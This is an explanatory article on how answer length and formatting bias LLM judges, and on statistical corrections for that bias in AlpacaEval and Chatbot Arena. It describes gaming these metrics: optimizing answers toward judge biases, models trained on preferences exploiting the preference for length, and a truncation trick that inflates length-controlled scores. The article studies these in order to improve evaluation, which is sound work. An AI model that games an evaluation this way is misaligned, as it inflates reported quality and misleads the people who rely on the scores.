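# Removing style confounds from AI evaluations: statistical adjustment compared with evaluation design

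## How style distorts scores, and two ways to correct for it

Requests for an explanation, a letter or advice usually have no single correct answer, so evaluators of large language models often rely on a judge, either a person or another language model, to rate each answer or pick the better of two. Both kinds of judge respond to presentation as well as content. They tend to give higher scores to longer answers and to answers with headings, lists and bold type, so a developer can raise a model's score without improving its answers. Evaluators can correct the scores afterwards with statistics, or change the evaluation so that presentation has less influence.

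Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. Model A answers in one sentence that it boils at about 70 °C, because the air pressure there is roughly a third of the pressure at sea level. Model B wrongly answers 85 °C, in bold, in a 250-word response with three headings, a bulleted list about air pressure and a paragraph on cooking at altitude. A judge who knows the physics picks A, but one who skims may well pick B because it looks more thorough.

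When this comparison is repeated over several hundred questions, with model A as the fixed baseline, B's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers B. If that rate is 60%, some of the wins presumably reflect better content and others reflect headings and length, but the win rate alone doesn't show how many of each there are. A style confound is a feature of presentation (length, formatting, tone) that changes a score without a matching change in the quality the score is meant to measure. Style confounds reduce a score's validity, which is how well it measures the quality it is said to measure over the tasks it is said to cover.

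### An early experiment with flawed answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, deliberately set up contests of this kind. They took 40 general questions that needed no special expertise and had GPT-4 write six kinds of answer to each: a correct one, one with a single minor factual error, one with about three minor errors, one with about three major errors, and two that were factually correct but had a language learner's spelling or grammar mistakes. Minor errors were typically invented names or wrong numbers, while major errors included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress. Each kind was written at about 100 words and at about 50, for 12 answers per question. They reviewed the answers by hand and edited those in which GPT-4 had not made the intended mistakes.

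Wu and Aji compared every pair of versions on every question, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-1, and a group of 377 crowd workers in the United States each judged the comparisons. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji then converted the judgments into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each version started at 1000, and a lead of d points implies an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

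| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammar mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

GPT-4 rated the long answers with several minor errors 110 points above the short correct ones, which by the formula gives them an expected score of about 65% against the short answers. The experts rated the two about equal. Crowd workers rated even the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones. GPT-4 did not do that on average, but Wu and Aji found individual cases in which it identified the errors and still chose the flawed answer. GPT-4 also rated answers with major factual errors above answers whose only fault was bad grammar.

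Several limitations weaken these numbers somewhat. The prompt for the model judges listed "level of detail" among the criteria, so part of their preference for length came from following the prompt. A 50-word answer may also give the reader less information. The crowd workers agreed with the other judges only slightly more than chance (Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.08 to 0.11), so small gaps in their column mean little. The model judges were the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, both several generations old by 2026. The study is good early evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't estimate how large the problem is for current judges.

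Wu and Aji then tried to fix this by having the judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. GPT-4's order reversed on accuracy, with the short correct answers scoring 1158 and the long ones with several minor errors scoring 993. On helpfulness, the long flawed answers stayed well ahead, 1248 to 1009. Rating accuracy separately hardly helped the crowd workers, who still put the long flawed answers first on accuracy, 1036 to 963.

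### Adjustment and design

Asking judges to rate accuracy separately is a design-side remedy. Such remedies change the tasks, comparisons or grading instructions before anyone collects judgments, so that style has less influence on them. Evaluators can also pair answers of similar length, give the judge a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria to check one by one), or choose tasks whose outcome a program can check.

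Statistical adjustment leaves the judging unchanged. The evaluator estimates how strongly measured style features affect the judgments, then removes that estimated effect from the score. The AlpacaEval leaderboard uses this method. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression that includes the difference in response length and reports the win rate it predicts when that difference is zero. Adjustment takes little work, and an evaluator can apply it to judgments collected years earlier. What it removes depends on where style falls in the causal chain between a model and its score.

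### Style as a mediator

The word "confound" is a little misleading here, because in statistics a confounder is a common cause of the two things under study. Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, retells William Cochran's comparison of death rates among men who smoked cigarettes and men who smoked pipes or cigars. Age affects both what men smoke and how soon they die, and the cigarette smokers were younger, so in the raw data cigarettes looked nearly the opposite of dangerous. When Cochran divided the men into nine age groups and compared men of similar age, death rates were about 50% higher among the cigarette smokers. Holding age fixed was right because tobacco has no effect on a man's age, so the adjustment removed none of tobacco's effect on death rates.

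Length is different because the model produces it. The model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the score, so length is a mediator. The model also affects the score through other paths, such as whether its facts are right. The raw win rate estimates the total effect of replacing the baseline with another model, which includes all of these paths. The direct effect is the effect that remains when the path through style is blocked.

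Epidemiologists have an exact definition for one version of this. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* gives the controlled direct effect at mediator level m as

CDE(m) = E[Y₁ₘ] − E[Y₀ₘ],

where Y is the outcome, 1 and 0 stand for treatment and control, and everyone's mediator is held at m. For an evaluation, Y is the judge's score, the treatment is the evaluated model, the control is the baseline, and m might be 200 words. The answer can depend on the m one picks. A model might beat the baseline at 50 words and lose to it at 500, and then there is no single figure for its quality "apart from length". *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* makes the same point about any exposure that interacts with its mediator.

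The direct effect may not be the right target for an evaluator. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) argue that an adjustment can't be called excessive until the effect being estimated is specified. Holding a mediator fixed always distorts an estimate of the total effect, but it may be appropriate for estimating a direct effect if certain assumptions hold. Choosing the target is difficult for answers to questions because length affects the score in two ways. Extra words can impress a judge who isn't reading closely, and they can also carry a fact, caveat or example that the reader needed. An evaluator would like to remove the first effect and keep the second, but a regression on length combines both in one coefficient.

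### What the regression removes

A small model makes this precise. Let the judge's score for an answer be

J = Q + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂,

where Q is the quality of the answer, s₁ is a style feature the evaluator measures (length, say) and s₂ is one the evaluator does not measure (a confident tone, say). The coefficients b₁ and b₂ are the unearned credit the judge gives for each. Now let quality itself vary with length at slope c, so that Q = q + c·s₁, with q the part of quality unrelated to length. Substituting gives

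J = q + (b₁ + c)s₁ + b₂s₂.

If q and s₂ are unrelated to s₁, a regression of J on s₁ recovers the slope b₁ + c. The adjusted score is then

A = J − (b₁ + c)s₁ = Q − c·s₁ + b₂s₂.

Suppose b₁ = 0.3, c = 0.2 and an answer has s₁ = 2, meaning it is two units longer than average. The adjustment removes (0.3 + 0.2) × 2 = 1.0 from its score, of which 0.6 was the judge's bias and 0.4 was real quality. Removing real quality along with style is called over-adjustment, and it happens because quality and style vary together.

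Collecting more judgments does not solve this problem, because the regression estimates only the sum b₁ + c. A slope of 0.5 could mean that the length effect is pure bias (b₁ = 0.5, c = 0) or pure substance (b₁ = 0, c = 0.5). The adjustment is correct in the first case but removes a full point of quality in the second. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) defines the corresponding error in epidemiology as control for an intermediate variable on a causal path, and likewise finds that the bias does not come from small samples. To separate b₁ from c, an evaluator needs either an independent measure of quality or an experiment that varies length while keeping the content the same.

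The adjusted score can also be too high. Suppose the extra words are padding that makes answers worse, so that c = −0.2. The slope is then only 0.1, so the adjustment removes 0.2 of the 0.6 in bias and the adjusted score overstates the answer's quality by 0.4. Adjusting for a mediator can also increase an estimated effect, although it is commonly assumed only to shrink it. In a simulation of education and breast cancer by Smit and colleagues, education raised the risk by 2 percentage points in total, but the estimate rose to 13 points after adjustment for smoking. Education reduced smoking in the simulation, and smoking raised the risk, so the adjustment removed this protective effect from the estimate.

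The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to raise the score. Optimization pressure is any process that selects models or answers for a high score, whether by prompting, picking the best of many samples, choosing among model variants, or training. A developer who tries ten variants and keeps the highest-ranked one is applying it, even without bad intent.

The adjusted score also equals q + b₂s₂. Along the fitted line, extra length no longer raises it, as intended, but a more confident tone still adds b₂ per unit. If b₂ = 0.25, a round of training that raises s₂ by 3 adds 0.75 to the adjusted score without improving quality. The adjustment also stops crediting useful detail, since an added paragraph that improves the answer by c for each unit of length leaves the adjusted score unchanged. The evaluator can measure tone and add it to the regression too. The same algebra then applies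 with two measured features. Each coefficient absorbs whatever real quality goes with its feature, and some third feature takes the role of s₂.

The slope can also go out of date. Dubois and colleagues point out that a style feature that predicts human preferences may predict them less well once model builders optimize against the metric. In the notation above, c falls as padding replaces detail, so a slope fitted to older answers no longer describes new ones.

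Changes to the evaluation's design affect other terms of the same equation. A judge with a narrower instruction may have a smaller b₁ and b₂ (GPT-4 on the accuracy question is an example), and comparing answers of equal length makes s₁ the same on both sides. But a narrower instruction can also narrow Q. If a judge checks only accuracy, the score measures only accuracy, and a developer who optimizes for it can let clarity or tact decline without lowering the score. Those qualities are missing because the judge never assessed them, not because a statistical adjustment removed them.

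### Models that only write long answers

Adjustment also requires what statisticians call positivity. To estimate how length affects a model's score, an analyst must observe responses of enough different lengths from that model. *The Role of Ambient Ozone in Epidemiologic Studies of Heat-Related Mortality* explains that variation in the mediator, here length, is needed only to separate out its part of an effect, not to estimate the total effect. A raw win rate, which reflects the total effect, can therefore be calculated for any model that answers the questions.

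Suppose a model always writes between 600 and 800 words, while the baseline writes 150. The model wins 55% of comparisons at 600 words and 60% at 800. Its estimated win rate at 150 words is about 44% if win rate changes linearly with length, and about 31% if it changes with the logarithm of length. Both curves fit the two observed win rates exactly. The model has never written a 150-word answer, so the data can't settle which curve is right, and the estimate depends on which one the analyst picks.

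Rubin describes the same situation in a marketing study. A drug company wanted to know whether visits from its sales representatives led doctors to write more prescriptions, and it had records on 100,000 doctors who had been visited and 150,000 who had not. The statisticians sorted the doctors into 15 groups by their estimated chance of a visit. The representatives had visited every doctor in the top two groups and none in the bottom four. Rubin says that any causal conclusion about those six groups would have to rest on untestable assumptions, but that the other nine allowed a comparison.

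An evaluator can sometimes do likewise and compare the models only at lengths both produce, but *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* warns that restricting a sample to the region of overlap changes the question being answered. If 3% of a model's answers are as short as the baseline's, the restricted estimate describes only that 3%, which may well be answers to the easy questions. The article also distinguishes gaps that arise by chance from those that arise because a combination is impossible. The gap left by a model whose training has made it verbose is close to the second kind, and a larger set of ordinary prompts won't fill it.

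### Rubin's argument for design

Rubin states his thesis in his title. He uses "design" to mean all the work on a study done before anyone sees the outcomes, including the choice of which groups to compare. Analysts who have not seen the outcomes cannot steer the study towards a result they like, even by accident, and they can find out early that two groups are too different to compare. Sometimes they should then abandon the dataset, because without strong scientific knowledge from elsewhere, "no amount of fancy analysis can salvage an inadequate data base". He takes the randomized experiment as his standard partly because random assignment balances the groups, in expectation, on unmeasured characteristics as well as measured ones. Regression on measured features does not protect against differences in unmeasured ones, which is the problem with s₂.

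He accepts that observational data can be useful. One of his examples is a US General Accounting Office study that compared two operations for breast cancer using about 5,000 recorded cases, and its results broadly agreed with those of six randomized trials. But the analysts had asked physicians which factors influenced the choice of operation, listed about twenty, and found all of them in the database. Nobody has a comparable list for the style of a written answer, and optimization gives developers a reason to find features that any such list would omit.

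The precedent applies only in part. Rubin balances groups on characteristics fixed before treatment, such as age, whereas an answer's length is determined after the model is chosen. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) generally advises against controlling for variables determined after treatment, though it allows exceptions. One danger is the loss of real effects described above. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) discusses another, collider bias, which appears when an analyst holds fixed a variable that has two causes. An answer's length depends on both the model and how much the question demands. If a terse model and a verbose one both wrote 300 words, the terse one was probably answering the more demanding question, so comparing them at equal length mixes differences between the models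 with differences between the questions. Giving both models the same question removes this problem, but not similar ones, such as those arising from how much each model happens to know about the topic.

This also affects design-side remedies. An evaluator who searches existing answers for pairs of equal length is still controlling for something the model determined. If the evaluator instead instructs both models to write 200 words, the evaluator sets the length, and to the extent that the models comply, the comparison is an experiment on the controlled direct effect at 200 words. This is much closer to what Rubin recommends than matching existing answers, but it doesn't show how the models would compare at the lengths their users get.

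Assessing a remedy therefore means finding out how much a developer who optimizes for the score can still gain without improving the answers. It also means finding out how much of the quality that readers care about goes unmeasured, either because the correction removed it or because the evaluation never covered it.

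## AlpacaEval: correcting win rates for length

AlpacaEval began as a development tool for Alpaca, an instruction-following model from Stanford University, and became a public leaderboard when other developers submitted their own models. It consists of 805 simple English instructions from several public datasets. The evaluated model answers each instruction, and a judge compares its answer with a fixed baseline model's answer.

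The first version of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo (the November 2023 preview version) as both. The judge receives the two answers in random order and outputs a single token that names the better one. The software reads the probability of each choice, so one comparison yields a preference such as 0.7 instead of a plain win or loss. The win rate is the average preference over the 805 instructions, as a percentage. According to the project documentation on PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page, a full run takes under three minutes and costs less than $10.

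Dubois and colleagues at first did not correct for length because human judges and the GPT-4 judge showed a similar preference for longer answers. According to the project's documentation on PyPI, when two answers differed by more than 30 characters, crowd workers preferred the longer one 64% of the time and the first GPT-4 judge 68%. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the crowd workers' majority choice 62% of the time, nearly as often as a single crowd worker matched the others (66%). The maintainers suspect that the crowd workers' preference reflects a weakness in how the project collected human judgments, rather than a real human preference for length.

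AlpacaEval's developers decided to correct for length after public use of the leaderboard showed how much a model could gain from longer answers. The correction therefore depends on their judgment, which the regression can't test, that the reward for length is mostly bias.

### The regression

To estimate the win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues use logistic regression, in which several terms add up to a number z and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that number into a probability. A z of 0 gives 50%, and positive values give more. For evaluated model m, baseline b and instruction x, the predicted preference for m is

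P = σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ·tanh(L/SD) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)·γₓ].

The model term, θₘ − θ_b, is the difference in general strength between the two models. In the length term, L is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, SD is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is a coefficient with a separate value for each evaluated model. Dubois and colleagues used tanh, which is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1, because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. The instruction term is included because the baseline may be much better at some tasks, such as coding, than at others. Here γₓ describes the difficulty of instruction x, and ψₘ − ψ_b describes how strongly model m's results depend on it.

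Dubois and colleagues first fit one regression to all the models on the leaderboard, more than 120 of them, with ψₘ − ψ_b fixed at 1, and keep only the 805 values of γₓ. They then fit each model's θ, φ and ψ separately to its own 805 judgments. The baseline never changes, so its θ and ψ are constants that the model's own values can absorb. Both steps use cross-validation and a penalty on large coefficients to avoid overfitting. Because each model gets its own fit, adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the published scores of the others.

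To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average what is left over all instructions:

LC win rate = 100 × average over x of σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)·γₓ].

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.2 and a length coefficient of 0.8, and its answer to an instruction with an instruction term of zero is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, z = −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 ≈ 0.41, and σ(0.41) is about 60%. Without the length term, z is −0.2, and σ(−0.2) is about 45%. If this instruction is typical, the leaderboard shows a raw win rate of about 60% and a length-controlled win rate of about 45%, so the model beats the baseline before the correction and loses to it afterward. Because tanh never exceeds 1, an answer two standard deviations longer would raise the predicted preference only to 64%, and even longer answers could not raise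 it above 65%.

Dubois and colleagues chose the terms so that the corrected number would still behave like a win rate. A baseline compared with itself must score exactly 50%, which they call the identity property. This holds because every term is zero when the two models and their answers are the same. Under the symmetry property, swapping the two models must turn a win rate of w into 100 − w. The swap reverses the sign of every term, and σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so the 45% in the example becomes 55%. Most other corrections, such as dividing by length, lack these properties, which makes a score of 45 hard to interpret. The same structure lets an analyst predict the win rate between two models that the judge never compared, by subtracting one model's terms from the other's.

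Because each model has its own φ, the regression has to estimate the effect of length from how one model's answers vary across 805 instructions. Those lengths were not randomly assigned, so φ can include real quality as well as bias. The correction may also have to extrapolate far from the lengths a model usually writes. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers a little over half as long as the baseline's on average, and the correction raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2%. The corrected figure is a prediction for answers some 80% longer than GPT-4 usually wrote, and it may include credit for detail that GPT-4 never supplied.

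### Asking models to write more or less

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues ran models under three prompts: the standard prompt, one that also asked for as much detail as possible, and one that also asked the model to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. The table lists each set of win rates in the order concise, standard, verbose, followed by the gap between the highest and the lowest.

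| Model | Raw win rate (%) | Gap (points) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 15.8 / 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 / 30.2 / 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 | 0.7 |
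| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 / 9.2 / 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 / 19.3 / 22.0 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 / 2.6 / 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 / 5.9 / 6.8 | 2.3 |

One sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate anywhere from 22.9% to 64.3%. After the correction the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Dubois and colleagues summarize the test with a normalized standard deviation, meaning the spread across the three prompts relative to the size of the score. It fell from about 25% to 10%. (The documentation on PyPI gives about 21% and 6%.)

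The improvement is uneven, though. Mixtral's corrected scores barely vary with the prompt, but Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15.2 points to 12.1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2. The relative spread of those two still fell because their corrected scores are higher. After correction, Claude 2.1 trails the June version of GPT-4 by five points when both use the standard prompt, but matches GPT-4's standard score when given the verbose prompt. So a developer could still gain something by asking for detail, though much less than before.

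It's also unclear how much the corrected scores should vary with length, since a concise answer may deserve a lower score. A metric that ignored detail altogether would do perfectly on this test. Dubois and colleagues have no human ratings of these answers, so some of the remaining 12-point difference for Claude 2.1 could reflect quality and some could be bias that the regression missed.

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

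Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.94 using raw win rates and 0.98 using length-controlled ones.

With so few models, the improvement is uncertain. A bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The Arena's voters may also favor long answers, which would make their votes an imperfect standard for judging a length correction.

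LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reported a lower correlation of 0.908 on 20 top models. That was about the same as for MT-Bench, an older benchmark with a model judge (0.913), and below Arena-Hard, LMSYS's own new benchmark (0.941). LMSYS ran Chatbot Arena and was presenting a competing benchmark, but the lower figure is plausible because models of similar strength are harder to rank correctly than models that range from very weak to very strong. The 0.98 is good evidence that the corrected metric ranks models well across a wide range of strength, but weaker evidence about differences among the top models.

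The changes in the ranking look sensible. Before the correction, Snorkel's fine-tuned version of Mistral, which submitted the best of 16 samples, had a win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus (29.0%) and GPT-4 (23.6%). After the correction, it had 30.0%, behind Claude 3 Opus (40.4%) and GPT-4 (38.1%). Proprietary models generally rose because they wrote shorter answers, while the models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained on preference judgments. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

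### Cutting answers short

A correction that compensates for short answers lets developers inflate win rates in a different way. A developer can keep only the answers that are much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. Suppose the developer keeps 5% of the answers, which win 60% of their comparisons, and the shortened answers win 1% of theirs. The raw win rate is then about 4%. But the regression can fit these data perfectly with a 60% win rate at equal length and a length effect that accounts for the shortened answers' lower win rate, so the length-controlled win rate is 60%.

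Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers. The damaged answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which the regression raised to 25.9%. To reduce this inflation, they regularized the regression with a small penalty on large values of φ. The regression can attribute the losses to length only if φ is very large, whereas a low model term explains many of the same losses without incurring the penalty. The penalized fit therefore attributes more of the losses to the answers being bad, which is the correct explanation. With the penalty, the corrected win rate was 12.2%, and the scores of ordinary models hardly changed.

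That is still more than three times the raw figure. But the trick would not have improved a submission's rank, since the unaltered GPT-4 entries near the top of the leaderboard had length-controlled win rates between 30% and 50%. The test therefore shows a weakness in the regression more than a practical way to climb the ranking. The penalty is a compromise, because a stronger one would stop the trick more completely but leave more of the length bias uncorrected in honest submissions.

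### Two simpler corrections

Users of the leaderboard had proposed other ways to correct for length, and Dubois and colleagues tested two of them. The length-normalized win rate is the raw win rate divided by a logistic function of the average difference in length between the two models' outputs. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one on the instructions where the model's output is longer than the baseline's and one on those where it is shorter.

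| Metric | Spread across verbosity prompts | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The length-balanced version is unreliable when one of its two groups is small. If a model writes more than the baseline on 780 instructions and less on 25, those 25 answers make up half of its score. This makes scores unstable for ordinary verbose models, and a developer who truncates answers can choose which ones end up in the small group. Length control does better than length balancing in every column.

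The comparison with the length-normalized version is closer. Length control does clearly better on the verbosity prompts but worse on truncation, which can gain a model 8.5 points under length control and 3.6 under length normalization. Its lead in correlation is 0.02, half the size of the improvement that had a p-value of 0.07, and Dubois and colleagues report no test of it. They also chose length control because it estimates a defined quantity, the direct effect, and its result can be read as a win rate. Those are good reasons for a public leaderboard, where many people have to interpret the numbers. An evaluator who only wanted a ranking and worried mainly about truncation could reasonably have picked length normalization, which has the simpler formula.

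### Limitations

Dubois and colleagues tested the method only on AlpacaEval, which has simple instructions and one judge prompt. They acknowledge that assuming people want to compare models at equal length is a simplification. The method also doesn't correct other faults of model judges, such as a preference for lists. An analyst could add such features to the regression, but the published metric corrects only for length.

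"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" briefly examines whether judges favor their own answers. Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each ranked five models in the same order as GPT-4 Turbo, the usual judge, but the scores varied a good deal. The June version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 20.5% with Claude as the judge and 34.3% with Mistral. A length-controlled win rate therefore has little meaning without knowing which judge produced it.

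The project's documentation recommends AlpacaEval for quick checks during development and advises against relying on it for important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

### The leaderboard and the metric since 2024

All of these tests date from early 2024, and the models in them are now several generations old. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page by the software vendor Klu, the maintainers last updated the leaderboard on 27 December 2024, so it includes no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed the same date for the latest change to the repository when it checked in March 2025. The maintainers still make small repairs to the software, and in August 2025 they added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge, but Klu warns that scores from a different judge are not comparable with those on the leaderboard.

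OpenAI is also retiring the original judge, the GPT-4 Turbo preview. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user wrote that OpenAI had already shut it off on 26 March 2026, while a list from OpenAI gave the date as 23 October 2026. Once it is gone, nobody can score a new model under the conditions in which Dubois and colleagues validated the metric.

Researchers still use the metric now that the leaderboard has ended, mainly to study preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) used it for the main result of *RainbowPO*, an increase from 22.92% to 51.66% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It remains the primary metric in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) and in *LSC-DPO* (2026), where the stated reason is that preference optimization can make answers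 longer.

The choice of metric can decide which training method looks best. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) lists scores for a model trained with DPO, the standard method, and with UIDPO, the variant the paper proposes. DPO has the higher raw win rate, 47.5% to 44.8%. After the length correction, UIDPO leads by 49.0% to 48.2%, because DPO's answers were about 10% longer. A lead of 0.8 points doesn't mean much, since a win rate near 50% on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. A second training run could also give a different score, and some papers report only single runs, such as *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026).

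Papers that report AlpacaEval results also use different procedures. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as both judge and baseline, and they caution that the strong correlation with Chatbot Arena applies to the default judge and baseline, which they had replaced. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports length-controlled win rates against text-davinci-003, the much weaker baseline from AlpacaEval's first version. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) keeps the 805 instructions but drops the regression. It instead instructs its judge, GPT-4.1 mini, not to prefer an answer merely because it is longer, which addresses length bias through evaluation design rather than statistical adjustment.

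Newer judges' preferences may also differ from the old judge's in more than length. *LSC-DPO* used currently available judges to rescore, on Arena-Hard, models that an earlier study had trained with various preference-optimization methods. All of them scored below their starting model, although the same methods had shown gains on AlpacaEval 2. The paper concluded that the new judging setups might not be comparable with the old and kept AlpacaEval 2 as a main evaluation. It is at least as likely that some of the gains depended on GPT-4 Turbo's particular preferences, and a length correction would not remove those gains.

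## Chatbot Arena: adding style to the ranking model

Dubois and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's human votes to check their length correction. The site's operators later found that those votes also depend on style, and in August 2024 they introduced their own correction. It resembles AlpacaEval's, but it uses human judges, adjusts for more style features, and covers all the models in one regression.

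The research group LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. The project became a company called LMArena in 2025 and now goes by Arena. Visitors to the site vote between two models and see the models' names only after voting (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

### From votes to scores

The ranking uses a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. Each model m has a strength βₘ, and the probability that model A beats model B is

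P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B),

where σ is the same logistic function as in AlpacaEval's regression. A gap of 0.405 in strength gives 60%. Unlike a plain average of wins, this method takes the strength of each model's opponents into account, and it can rank two models that have never met.

To estimate the strengths, the operators run a logistic regression on all n votes. For vote i, xᵢ is a list with one entry per model: 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the one on the right and 0 for all the others. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. The estimate is

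β̂ = the β that minimizes (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(σ(xᵢ·β), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the actual result. Only differences between strengths matter, so the operators fix one model's score and express the others relative to it. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, for example, Mixtral 8x7B always has 1114 points. On this Elo scale, a strength gap of 0.405 is about 70 points.

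### The style terms

LMSYS introduced style control in *Does style matter?* to explain two puzzles. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, while Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. LMSYS kept the regression and added terms for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z).

Here z lists four differences between the answers: length in tokens (word fragments) and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. The coefficients γ measure how much each difference affects the vote. The regression estimates β and γ together by minimizing (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(σ(xᵢ·β + zᵢ·γ), yᵢ). The style-controlled score is β̂, which estimates how strong a model would be if its answers and its opponents' had the same length and formatting.

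If f is the count of some feature, the difference in that feature is

z = normalize[(f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B)],

where the normalization puts all four features on a common scale. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, the ratio is −20/1020, or about −0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it is −20/60, or about −0.33. The same gap of 20 tokens therefore counts about 17 times as much between the short answers. AlpacaEval's formula starts from the absolute difference and treats the two cases alike.

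LMSYS published the coefficients for three versions of the regression:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual when comparing coefficients, an answer one unit longer than its rival wins 56% of otherwise even contests. This is an advantage of about 43 Elo points, compared with about 4 for one unit of headers. If model A beats model B 60% of the time with answers that are always one unit longer but formatted alike, the gap in strength after controlling for style is 0.405 − 0.249 = 0.156. A's lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to 27, and A would be expected to win 54% of contests at equal length.

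The second row shows how a coefficient can absorb the effect of a variable left out of the regression. When length is omitted, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold type roughly triples, presumably because heavily formatted answers are also longer. Unmeasured quality can inflate a coefficient in the same way, which leads to over-adjustment. LMSYS acknowledges this, calls the analysis observational, and notes that working through the steps of a reasoning question can make an answer both longer and better.

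Style control uses one set of coefficients for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each. This helps with models that only write long answers, because the length effect can be estimated from other models' battles. But it assumes that an extra paragraph has the same effect on voters whichever model wrote it. And because each model has its own strength term, the regression estimates the length effect mostly from battles in which the length gap between two models' answers is larger or smaller than usual for that pair. It then applies that estimate to the usual gap, which may relate to quality differently. For example, a model may generally pad its answers, but also write more than usual when it knows more about the question.

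### Changes in the ranking

The table lists some of the overall ranks from August 2024, before and after the corrections.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The first four models shared sixth place before the correction. As LMArena later explained, a model's rank at the time was one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own, so models with overlapping intervals could tie. Llama-3.1-405B ranked sixth overall both before and after the correction, although LMSYS wrote that it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, which had been tied with Llama, dropped well below it. On hard prompts, Llama rose from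 fourth to third and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first, while GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from fifth to thirteenth.

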